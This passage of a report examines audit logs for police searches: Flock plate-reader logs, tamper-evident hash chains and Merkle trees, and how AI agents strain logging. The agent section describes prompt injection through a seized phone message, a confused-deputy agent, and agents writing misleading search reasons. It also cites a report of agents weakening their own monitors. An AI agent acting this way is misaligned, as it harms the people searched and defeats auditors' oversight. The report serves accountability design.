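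There is little public evidence that the tracker catches police misuse. Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer* records a 48-euro fine in 2020 for an Estonian police officer who looked up personal data in a police database for private purposes, but not how the misuse was discovered. Via Baltica's *Estonia* describes a scandal over officials' unauthorized access to bank accounts, after which the Ministry of Justice planned to audit such requests. It isn't clear that the tracker helped uncover either case. The tracker may still deter officials who know that the person they look up could see a record of the search.

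A similar tool for plate readers would have helped the woman in Braselton, who needed proof that a police chief was tracking her. It could show most searches after a few months and withhold the rest only while a supervisor outside the case confirmed that the investigation was still open. But a plate identifies the car rather than the driver, so if the tool notified the registered owner, a violent husband could learn that the police had searched for the car his wife used to escape.

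## Protecting a log from alteration and deletion

Anyone who reads a released log has to trust that nobody changed it before its release. With license plate readers, that mostly means trusting the supplier, because Flock keeps the audit logs on its own systems and police agencies view them or download copies.

### Who can change the entries

In June 2025, Flock's chief executive wrote that every search and its reason are "preserved permanently in the audit trail" of each agency whose cameras the search covered. Van Pelt quotes this and a November 11 company post promising "immutable accountability." Four weeks after that post, Flock announced that it would remove names, plates and typed reasons from network audit logs, so the promise of permanence was only company policy.

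Flock also stores the record of its own employees' searches, including 27 that Have I Been Flocked? attributes to a machine learning engineer. Anyone checking these searches would have to rely on logs that the company controls.

Outsiders have seen published log entries change. Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* describes an AI-assisted comparison of repeated downloads of public log files. Each day, about 3% to 7% of the entries for overlapping dates disappeared, and an equal number of different entries with the same dates replaced them. In one set of eight downloads, 17 entries disappeared and later reappeared.

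The analysis calls this "highly suspicious," but somebody hiding a search would have little reason to restore it later. The same pattern would appear if each export showed a new selection of a fixed number of entries per day. The exported files alone don't show whether the full log has changed.

The site could make this comparison only because it had kept its earlier downloads. A similar site, EyesOnFlock, collected the public files until Flock blocked it, according to Have I Been Flocked's *The Memory Hole*. Independent copies can reveal a change, but if a critic's copy differs from the company's file, a judge can't tell from the files alone which side altered its version.

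The agency under scrutiny may also control the log. In August 2026 a county council in South Carolina demanded that Flock audit logs be preserved after the sheriff canceled the contract. *South Carolina County Demands Preservation Of Flock Audit Logs* (Wood, 2026) reports that the sheriff said he wanted to save taxpayers money and that the council questioned the timing. A council in this position depends on the sheriff and the supplier to keep the logs, unless it already has a copy.

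### What remains after seven days

An intact log can still lose much of its value if the data it refers to is deleted. In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period for plate data from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep the periods they had already chosen. Flock says that it "hard deletes" the data once the period ends and that nobody can retrieve it afterward.

Suppose an officer searches for a woman's car on June 1 and an auditor opens the log entry on June 20. The auditor can see who searched, when and for which plate. But under a rule that deletes sightings after seven days, any sightings the officer saw are gone, so the auditor can't tell whether the search revealed where she was sleeping or found nothing.

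For longer investigations, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which lets detectives move selected plate data into separate storage. Langley says this is for exceptional cases, since more than 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. But Evidence Mode will do little for audits, because an officer who is stalking somebody won't choose to preserve the proof.

Keeping all the images for auditors would undo the privacy benefit of the short retention period. The system could instead keep only what each search returned, encrypted so that auditors can open it but officers can't search it. If even that would keep too much data, the log entry could hold just the number of sightings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the results. Investigators couldn't recover the sightings from the fingerprint, but they could check whether a printout in a case file matched what the search had returned.

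### Fingerprints and chains

The usual fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

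As with codes computed from license plates, someone could guess a short or predictable result, such as "no sightings," and see whether its hash matched. The system can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the results before hashing them.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. They could update the hash stored in entry 4, but this would change entry 4's own hash and break the link to entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite all of it this way, or cut off the last few entries.

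In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to protect existing log entries from an intruder who breaks in later. The logging computer uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry and attaches the tag to the entry. At regular intervals, it calculates a new key from the old one by a method that nobody can reverse, then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday finds only Friday's key and can't forge Monday's tags. Bellare and Yee (2001) developed the theory of such keys and applied it to access logs.

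This works if the log's keeper is honest until the break-in. But a police agency that runs its own log could save the first key and rewrite everything. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for keepers who may be dishonest from the start. The keeper must regularly prove to outsiders that the old entries are unchanged.

### A tree with four entries

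The design builds on the Merkle tree, in which software hashes each log entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how it works. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. The entries' own hashes in this table are invented.

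| Part of the tree | Calculation | Original | After someone alters entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Hash of the entry | 17 | 17 |
| Entry 2 | Hash of the entry | 52 | 52 |
| Entry 3 | Hash of the entry | 38 | 64 |
| Entry 4 | Hash of the entry | 71 | 71 |
| Left pair | 3 × entry 1 + 7 × entry 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Right pair | 3 × entry 3 + 7 × entry 4 | 11 | 89 |
| Root | 3 × left pair + 7 × right pair | 22 | 68 |

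If the agency published the root 22 before the change, anyone who recalculates the tree afterwards will get 68 and know that the log has changed.

The tree also lets an agency prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing anything about what is in the other three. For entry 3, the agency gives a defense lawyer the entry and two hashes, 71 for entry 4 and 15 for the left pair. The lawyer can hash the entry to get 38, combine it with 71 to get 11, and then combine 15 with 11 to get 22, which matches the published root.

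Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. With a hash chain, the lawyer might have to check every later entry. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

The software is also fast enough to log police searches. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could log a day's worth of searches in EFF's dataset, roughly 40,000, in about 23 seconds.

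### Who keeps the root

An agency that alters entry 3 can recalculate the root and publish 68 as the original. Only someone who had already recorded the real root, 22, can detect the fraud. The agency therefore has to give each new root to someone it doesn't control, such as a court, a state auditor or a data protection authority. Because the root is only 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the entries, police have little reason to object.

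How often the agency lodges a root also matters. If it lodges one every midnight, an officer who searches at 9 a.m. has 15 hours to get a friend among the system's administrators to delete the entry. Crosby and Wallach's design closes most of this gap by producing a signed root after every entry. The computer that submitted the entry immediately sends the root to auditors.

A series of roots isn't enough by itself to reveal an alteration. An agency could lodge the log's root on Monday, alter entry 3 on Tuesday, and lodge the altered log's root on Friday. Both roots would look valid, and the agency could produce a correct proof for the altered entry using Friday's root.

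A consistency proof exposes this because it must show that Friday's log begins with exactly the entries it held on Monday. Suppose the agency has added two entries since Monday, and their hashes combine to 17. An auditor who kept Monday's root, 22, gets the 17 from the agency and calculates 3 × 22 + 7 × 17 = 185, so Friday's root should be 85 if the earlier entries are unchanged. If the agency had altered entry 3, Friday's root would be 23. Under the toy rule, the agency could hide the change by handing over 51 instead of 17, since 3 × 22 + 7 × 51 = 423, but with a real hash it would have no practical way to find a number that works.

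A dishonest agency might also show one version of the log to a court and another to a regulator. Each version could pass every test, so the people who hold the roots have to compare them. Crosby and Wallach's method needs at least one incorruptible auditor.

Some designs publish the root on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organization controls. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging proposal for AI agents, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider this justified when the parties haven't agreed in advance on a neutral record keeper. For police logs, a legislature can name one, such as a state auditor's office, so a blockchain would usually be unnecessary.

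None of this prevents deletion or recovers a deleted entry, so an agency also needs a copy stored elsewhere. The FBI already sends its search logs to Justice Department lawyers every week, which protects those entries from later changes at the FBI. Crosby and Wallach's design also allows for lawful deletion, because the keeper can remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others.

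### Sealed surveillance orders

Two designs from 2018 apply these tools to secret government access to data. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) deals with US court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the user. The seals are meant to be temporary, but courts often forget to lift them.

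In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public ledger, a list that people can add to but not edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to each order and the date when its seal expires. The commitment is a hash of the order with a random number added, so it fixes the text without revealing it.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to it. They add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the request names the same account as the judge's order without learning which account it is.
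3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it complied with the order.
4. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the original commitment.

A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, a forged order would have had no commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

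The courts can also publish totals without telling one another their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. A judge who issued seven orders might send large positive and negative numbers that add up to seven. The appeals courts then calculate the national total together, and the judge's figure stays private as long as at least one appeals court is honest and secure.

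These features can still reveal sensitive information. In a district with few surveillance orders, a criminal group might infer from a new commitment that a judge has approved surveillance. A court could therefore post under the name of a larger group of courts, and the police could prove that a request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one. Grouping courts, however, gives the public less detail about which ones approve the most surveillance.

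In 2018 MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

### Letting people check their own entries

*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, VAMS, that gives more information to the person whose records the state obtains. One of the paper's main examples is British police requests for phone and internet records, which show who contacted whom and when. VAMS adds every request to a log that nobody can secretly edit, and encrypts the contents so that only the person concerned and an official auditor can read them.

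People find their own entries through labels. The software calculates each label from two private identifiers, one used by the police and one by the phone company, and a counter that changes with every request. Someone who knows both identifiers can calculate the possible labels and look them up. To everyone else, two requests about the same person look unrelated.

VAMS also lets the public check the auditor's statistics. In the simplest version of its method, the auditor turns each request into three records, two with the true answer and one with the opposite. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests were urgent. Those 300 produce 600 records marked "urgent" and the other 700 produce one each, for a total of 1,300. Anyone can subtract 1,000 to get the true figure of 300, but no single record shows whether a particular request was urgent. Statistics on combinations of answers are estimates, but in tests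 with a million records, the error was below 2% for the more common combinations.

| | Court-order system of Frankle and colleagues | VAMS |
|---|---|---|
| What the person concerned sees | Nothing about the order until the seal expires | Every request about them |
| What officials see | Judges, police and companies see the cases they handle | The auditor sees every request |
| What the public sees | That an order exists, when its seal ends, whether later steps match it, and national totals | That requests exist, and statistics that anyone can recalculate |
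| Measured cost | 287 bytes per proof, and under 20 seconds to add up totals from 1,000 simulated judges | 65 or 35 milliseconds to add an entry, and at most 40 or 102 entries a second, depending on the software |

Both systems are fast enough for practical use. British authorities made about 750,000 requests a year for communications data, and the slower version of VAMS could log that many in a little over five hours. Some calculations in the court system are slower. For example, finding out how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data could take tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

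VAMS has a more serious problem for police work, since a suspect could check the log as easily as anyone else. The police could withhold the identifiers until an investigation ended, but then someone independent would have to make sure the police released them. The court system handles this better because each order has a public date on which its secrecy should end.

### Unaltered entries and missing searches

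All these methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since the agency lodged the root. They don't show that every search has an entry (completeness) or that the reason in an entry is true. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder. Frankle and colleagues write that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events.

Both 2018 designs involve two separate parties, which gives the log some protection. If the police ask a phone company for records without logging the request, the company can notice and report it. Hicks and colleagues assume that the police and the company don't collude, because together they could bypass the system. In the court system, a judge might still discover the missing entries if prosecutors later used the data at trial.

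That protection disappears when an agency searches data it already holds. The FBI's filter tool searched the bureau's own store of intercepted messages, so no outside company saw a request. A Merkle tree of the FBI's query log would have passed every test even though it contained none of the searches the tool failed to record.

A tamper-evident log also wouldn't detect a reason that was false when it was entered. It would have preserved the closed case number that the Tooele County detective typed, which would have stopped him from replacing it with a better excuse later, but it wouldn't have shown that the search was improper.

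Finding missing entries requires a second record of the same searches. Flock's network audit logs partly provide one. If a search appears in the log of a town in Washington state but not in the organization audit log of the Texas agency that ran it, the Texas log is incomplete. This check works only for searches that reach other agencies' cameras. The same company also produces both logs, so a search that its software never recorded would be missing from both. An outside body could provide a stronger check by counting the answers the database sends out and comparing that count with the number of log entries.

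## What changes when an AI agent runs the searches

In nearly all the cases so far, a person started each search. An AI agent takes one instruction, carries it out in several steps and chooses the searches itself. Each action it takes on another system, such as a database search, is called a tool call. The usual log entry has room for one operator, one search and one reason, so it doesn't easily fit an agent's work.

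### Flock's OS Investigate

In August 2026, WIRED reported that Flock was testing OS Investigate, an AI tool that lets police search for people and vehicles by how they move. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* explains that the reporters, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, reconstructed the tool's screens from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They could not use the tool itself.

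The screens offer 69 prewritten prompts, all of which officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 14 need no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over the past 14 days. The officer doesn't have to name a crime that anyone witnessed, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*.

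OS Investigate can combine plate sightings with case files, arrest records, 911 logs and commercial identity databases. From a plate, it can find the owner's name, address, relatives and online accounts. One prompt has the tool find people with at least three arrests in two years, map where they live and prepare a detailed "workup" on three of them. The tool looks like an agent because a task like that takes several steps. But the files didn't include the instructions that guide its model, so it is unclear how many of the steps the software chooses itself.

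Flock did not dispute these features. It said that a small group of police agencies was helping to develop the tool, that the tool was separate from its plate-reader product, and that the capabilities might change before a wider release. In July 2025, *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) had already criticized the company for starting to offer software that picks out suspicious driving patterns. Buchodi, a security researcher who worked on the reconstruction, thought such searches could flag many innocent activities but might also be quite useful to investigators.

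WIRED's reporters learned less about OS Investigate's logging. The tool asks for a reason, but doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail. Flock's servers might enforce stricter rules that the reporters couldn't see. An agreement screen in Flock's existing search software reads "all queries and metadata are recorded," according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. That promise may not cover OS Investigate, and it doesn't define a query. If one prompt leads to 100 database searches, Flock could log the prompt, the searches or both, and a police chief would need to know which before relying on the log.

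### AI tools already in government use

Official accounts suggest that American police and immigration agencies use few agents so far. ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said in May 2026 that the agency was "not using a lot of those features" and had no plans to do so, according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). The FBI's chief AI officer said the bureau needed more transparency from the products on sale. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid, listed agents in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, but a listing doesn't mean an agent decides anyone's benefits.

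The best-documented AI tool in immigration enforcement is ELITE, which Palantir, a data analysis company, built for ICE. The federal inventory lists ELITE as generative AI rather than in its separate class for agents. DHS AI Explorer, a website that displays the inventory, defines agents as systems that take autonomous actions. ELITE's entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, says that ICE has used the tool since June 2025 to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and that officers check the results before acting.

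ICE's user guide, which 404 Media obtained, describes a broader tool. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, citing 404 Media, reports that the tool maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the address. ICE officers can use the map to pick neighborhoods for raids. Both descriptions may be accurate if AI extracts the addresses and ordinary software draws the map. But an officer can choose a neighborhood from the map without typing anyone's name, so a log of name searches would have no record of that choice.

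Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE also opened the app to new hires before they had passed background checks. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law required for ELITE.

British police use simpler automation to copy information from crime reports into police databases, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). British forces are also developing more capable tools with Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyze mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

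The federal inventory of AI uses does not reliably show when agencies start using agents. It listed 3,611 uses for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report some uses of off-the-shelf products in bulk, so an agent added to office software as a new feature might not get its own entry.

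Inventory entries can also be late or lose information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. In the same July 2026 update, ICE moved its license plate capture tool back to pilot status and deleted all the entries on safeguards.

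### One instruction, 121 searches

Flock Safety's *What Happens if Law Enforcement Misuses the Flock System* says the company's logs record "who searched what, when, and why." With an agent, each of these can have more than one answer. Suppose a detective types, "Find likely witnesses to the break-in at the Elm Street pharmacy and tell me who is worth talking to." In this invented example, the agent works as follows:

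| Step | Tool calls | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search the cameras near the pharmacy | 1 | The 40 cars seen there most often |
| Look up the registered owners | 40 | Names and addresses |
| Check the owners' arrest records | 40 | Past arrests |
| Check 911 calls from their addresses | 40 | Reports of burglaries, fights and illness |
| Compare the results and write a summary | 0 | Three names, with comments on each |

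The agent ran 121 searches to answer the detective's one request. Norfolk's officers run about 315 plate searches a day. If each of those were instead a request that led an agent to run 121 searches, the log would gain about 38,000 entries a day. A reviewer who spent a minute on each entry would need about 635 hours to read one day's log, compared with a little over five hours now. A team that could still read only 315 entries a day would cover 0.8% of the log. This would lower the chance that somebody reviews an improper search, which is the third factor in the exposure formula.

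A log of only the detective's instruction would be short, but it would omit the 120 searches about the cars' owners. That would lower the chance that a search is recorded, which is the first factor. The victim in Braselton could find the police chief's searches by checking the logs for her own plate, because he had entered it each time. The car owners in the pharmacy example couldn't do the same, because the detective never enters a plate and the 40 cars appear only in the results.

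A standing instruction could hide stalking in the same way. The number of searches made the Braselton chief's purpose obvious. An officer could instead ask an agent once for a report every evening on where a car had been. If the log held only that instruction, a detector that counts searches would count one. Flock's software already has a similar feature for video. TechRadar describes a watchlist that monitors part of a city until the cameras detect someone who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs."

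### Whose name goes in the log

An agent often searches through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. If the detective's department connected its agent to the state's driver's license database this way, the state's log would show 40 lookups by an account called something like "investigate-agent." Only the department could identify the officer behind them, and only if it had kept its own record. The second factor, the chance that an entry leads to the right person, would then depend on matching two logs.

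In the Minnesota case of Anne Rasmusson, investigators could count the officers who had looked up her license record because each had used their own account. If all of them had used one department's agent, the state's log would have shown a single user.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on who is responsible for an agent's actions. It notes that the person who makes a request, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the login and the database that returns the results can all be separate. An agent may also divide a task among other agents with their own logins. The review finds few documented systems in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, limit it to what that person had authorized, and challenge it afterwards.

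An AI agent that runs searches can become a "confused deputy," a program that uses its own permissions for somebody who doesn't have them. For example, a trainee who can't open arrest records might ask an agent whose account can open them to summarize everything about a neighbor. The arrest database would log an authorized search by the agent's account.

An agent sometimes runs a search that nobody in the police asked for. This can happen through prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Suppose police seize a phone and have an agent summarize its messages. If one message says to look up a certain license plate and include the owner's address in the summary, a poorly protected agent might do it. The log would then name the officer who requested the summary, even though that officer might never have heard of the plate.

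### A good reason for every search

Many officers filled in the reason field carelessly, which helped auditors, because a supervisor who sees an entry like "LMAO" knows to ask questions. An agent can write a clear, specific reason for each search in seconds, such as "Owner lookup to identify potential witnesses to burglary, case 26-1187." It can also add the case code, so all 121 searches would meet Flock's new requirement.

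If the detective slipped a former partner's plate into the instruction, the agent would probably describe it as another vehicle of interest, in the same style as the rest. A well-written reason is therefore weak evidence that a search was proper, which reduces the fourth factor, the chance that a reviewer recognizes misuse. In the Johnson County search, an agent asked to find the woman's car could well have written "locate missing person" and left out the abortion.

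The FBI's rules have staff type a reason for a search, which likely makes them think about whether the search is proper. Letting an AI agent write the reason would also remove that benefit.

An agent can produce the evidence that makes its searches look justified. An explanation-based audit would clear a search if the plate appeared in one of the officer's open cases. If the agent saves its summary to the case file, every plate in the summary will appear there, including the former partner's. The audit would have to ignore anything added to the file after the search began.

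The officer's own words are harder to replace with a short label. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told WIRED that asking an AI whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce different results from telling it to "find me criminal patterns." An entry that said only "witness search" would not show such differences in wording or any edits the officer had made to a prewritten prompt.

The prompts police have typed into Flock's existing video search show how revealing exact words can be. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes 404 Media's finding that police had used the cameras to search for people at least hundreds of times, with prompts such as "person on skateboard." Some prompts mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. TechRadar reports that the software blocks some terms related to race, so the searches that mentioned race may be older than the block or have got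 around it. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log records in which police used loitering labels to find footage of people in cars and on foot.

### Conclusions that no single search shows

Each search in the pharmacy example could be ordinary, since officers look up car owners and past 911 calls all the time. But an agent that finds a car parked near a clinic every Tuesday and an ambulance call from the owner's address might conclude that the owner is seriously ill. No entry in the log would contain that conclusion, although it is the most private information the agent produced. A reviewer reading the entries one by one would see nothing improper, which also weakens the fourth factor.

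Surapani and colleagues call limits on combining data "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. Permission systems usually check whether a person or program may open a record, but they seldom check what that person or program has already opened and what the records reveal together.

The conclusion can also be wrong. Suppose 50,000 cars pass a city's cameras in three days and 10 of them belong to a shoplifting ring. A search for cars that visited three or more shops finds 8 of the 10, along with 2% of the others. The list then has about 1,000 innocent drivers and 8 thieves, so a driver on it has less than a 1% chance of being in the ring. If the agent then collects names and relatives for everyone on the list, the police will have files on about 1,000 innocent people because they visited several shops. The log might show one proper-looking search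 with a valid case code.

ELITE's confidence score raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. If immigration agents raid the wrong house because the score was too high, a log of who viewed the address won't show why the software rated it so highly.

### When the model changes

A company can update an agent's model without changing anything the police see. Suppose that after an update the pharmacy agent checks 80 cars instead of 40. The same instruction now leads to 241 searches, and 40 more people have their arrest records and 911 calls checked, though nobody at the department decided to widen the search. An auditor who compares the logs from before and after the update might suspect that detectives had started snooping, or might accept the higher number as normal and miss a detective who was snooping. Either mistake makes misuse harder to recognize, which is the fourth factor.

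Agencies may not have to approve such changes one at a time. At the conference FedScoop covered, Matthew Elliston, an assistant director at ICE, said that Palantir's improvements to its system were all part of the agency's contract. This helps ICE get corrections without negotiating for each one. But if the log doesn't record which version of the model was running, a defense lawyer who repeats a search a year later can't tell whether a different answer comes from new data or a new model.

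An update could also weaken the first factor if the new version reached a database by a route the log didn't cover. In October 2026, ABC News reported cases in which AI agents had weakened the systems that monitor them, so an agent should not control its own log.

### Chatbot records and public records law

Journalists have already used public records laws to obtain officials' conversations with AI. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. The conversations, though not scandalous, showed what a minister wanted to know and the answers he received, which a finished speech or policy paper wouldn't show.

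His department first refused to release his conversations because his history mixed personal and official use. It released the official ones after New Scientist narrowed its request to those. Narrowing the request was a reasonable way to protect his privacy, but it left the department to decide which conversations were official.

In Washington State, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to draft letters, policy documents and emails to residents. ChatGPT wrote most of one letter in which Bellingham's mayor supported the Lummi Nation's application for state funding, and nobody could have learned this from the letter itself.

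A log of an agent's searches wouldn't include this kind of information. In the pharmacy example, the detective's conversation with the agent might show that he kept steering it toward one person, but the 121 log entries would show only what the agent looked up. Chatbot records are easy to lose, though. A user can delete a conversation from an ordinary account, and an official who uses a personal account may leave no record on the government's systems.

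A police officer can also paste a case file into a free chatbot on a personal phone, which leaves no entry in any police log. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, searched version 6.1 of the FBI's security policy for criminal justice information and found no rule on generative AI. The policy mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware, though its general rules on sharing criminal justice information still apply.

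Britain's police watchdog is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The detective allegedly used Copilot, an AI assistant, to make decisions in criminal cases. The finished case files might not show which decisions came from the assistant, so saved prompts could be important evidence for either side.

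### Draft One and SB 524

When EFF examined Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, in 2025, the software wrote a first draft from body camera audio. The officer then edited the text and copied it into a report, and the software did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

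Few officers keep early drafts of the reports they write themselves, but every version of those reports is the officer's own work. With Draft One, a mistake may come from the software or the officer, and a court can't tell which without the first draft. An officer who contradicts a report at trial can blame the AI, and the defense can't check whether that's true.

For example, unless somebody saved the first draft of the Johnson County report written with Draft One, readers can't tell whether the sergeant chose the phrase "legal implications of the situation" or the software used it to summarize a much blunter conversation.

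Under California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, police officers must disclose in an official report that they used AI to write it, and agencies must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report. Agencies must also maintain an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio it worked from. A defense lawyer can then compare the draft with the recording to find the AI's mistakes, and with the final report to find the officer's changes.

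The question will come up elsewhere as AI report writing spreads. In the Australian news article *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, Sainsbury (2026) writes that law enforcement agencies have spent $400 million on Axon's tasers, cameras and cloud storage, and that AI-written police reports are next.

SB 524 is a good model for reports but covers only part of an agent's work. If the detective in the pharmacy case had an agent write the official report, the law would require the department to keep the first draft and identify the detective. It would not require a list of the 121 searches, because the audit trail only has to identify recordings. If the detective instead read the agent's summary, questioned the three people it named and wrote the report without AI, the law probably wouldn't require the department to keep the summary.

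## A logging design for state AI agents

SB 524 preserves the first draft of a police report, but a court or inspector checking an AI agent's work also needs the officer's instruction, every search the agent ran because of it, and what the officer did with the answer. A log can link these records if its basic unit is the task, meaning one instruction from a person and everything an agent does to carry it out.

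Researchers and standards groups published many of the parts for such a log in 2026, mostly for businesses. Experience with police logs suggests a few more. The researchers tested some of the parts separately, on software outside policing. Their results are better evidence that each of those parts can work than that a police department could run them all together.

### What the record has to settle

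*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor can reach a sound verdict on an agent's action only if the record has five properties. The police examples in the table are invented.

| Property | What the auditor must be able to find out | How a police log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | An entry shows a license lookup but not the plate |
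| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action | The log omits that a supervisor refused the first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | The log has no field for approval, though the rules require it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | An entry names only the agent's service account |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

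To make policies checkable, log designers should start with the rules an agency has to follow and work out which fields are needed to check each one. Suppose a department lets its agent open arrest records only after a sergeant approves. If the log has no approval field, an auditor can't tell whether anybody followed the rule, even with a million entries. The auditor should then record the result as "undecidable" rather than "complied".

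*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to the general claims that organizations make, such as "a person approves every external email." To make such a claim checkable, an organization has to specify four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. A police chief who claims that "every agent search has a case behind it" would need to specify the same four things, including whether the rule counts a closed case or a case that the officer opened after the search.

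Courts usually judge a government agency's decision from the administrative record, which contains the information and alternatives the agency considered, and its reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that agencies assisted by AI need a new kind of record because AI reasoning doesn't fit the traditional form. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can support a legal finding only if it connects events to legal categories and to facts such as who had authority. An entry reading "agent opened arrest record" wouldn't help a judge decide whether the search was lawful unless it was linked to an officer and a legal power.

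### The fields of a task record

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose four types of record: conversations with the user, actions on other systems, handovers of authority from one agent to another, and changes in what an agent may do. Their proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead put eight kinds of information into each log entry, from the action the model proposed to what changed as a result.

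The software security group OWASP has a shorter requirement for important actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative. The log must capture "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes," as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The table combines these proposals with fields that the police cases suggest.

| Field | What it holds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | One number that links every entry in the task | Published: Kühlewind and Birkholz |
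| Instruction | The officer's exact words, including follow-ups and edits to a prewritten prompt | Published: Kühlewind and Birkholz. Edits inferred from Flock's OS Investigate |
| Requestor | The person who wanted the information, if it wasn't the officer | Inferred from searches that local police ran for ICE |
| Legal authority | The case code, and the law, warrant or policy that permits the task | Published in general terms: *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Case code inferred from police logs |
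| Approver | The approver's name, the time and the exact searches approved | Published: Zhao |
| Agent and model | The versions of the agent, its model and its tools | Published: Zhao; Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Tool calls | The database, full arguments and time of each search | Published: Nian and colleagues |
| Source of the search term | Where the agent got the plate, name or address | Published: Bindschaedler and colleagues |
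| Results | A hash of what came back, and the number of records | Hash published: Kühlewind and Birkholz. Number inferred from Flock's seven-day deletion |
| Refused searches | The attempt, the rule that blocked it and any retry | Published: Nian and colleagues. Retries inferred from Flock's word filters |
| Agent's answer | The original summary, before anybody edits it | Inferred from Draft One |
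| Human decision | What the officer did next, and on what other evidence | Inferred from wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches |

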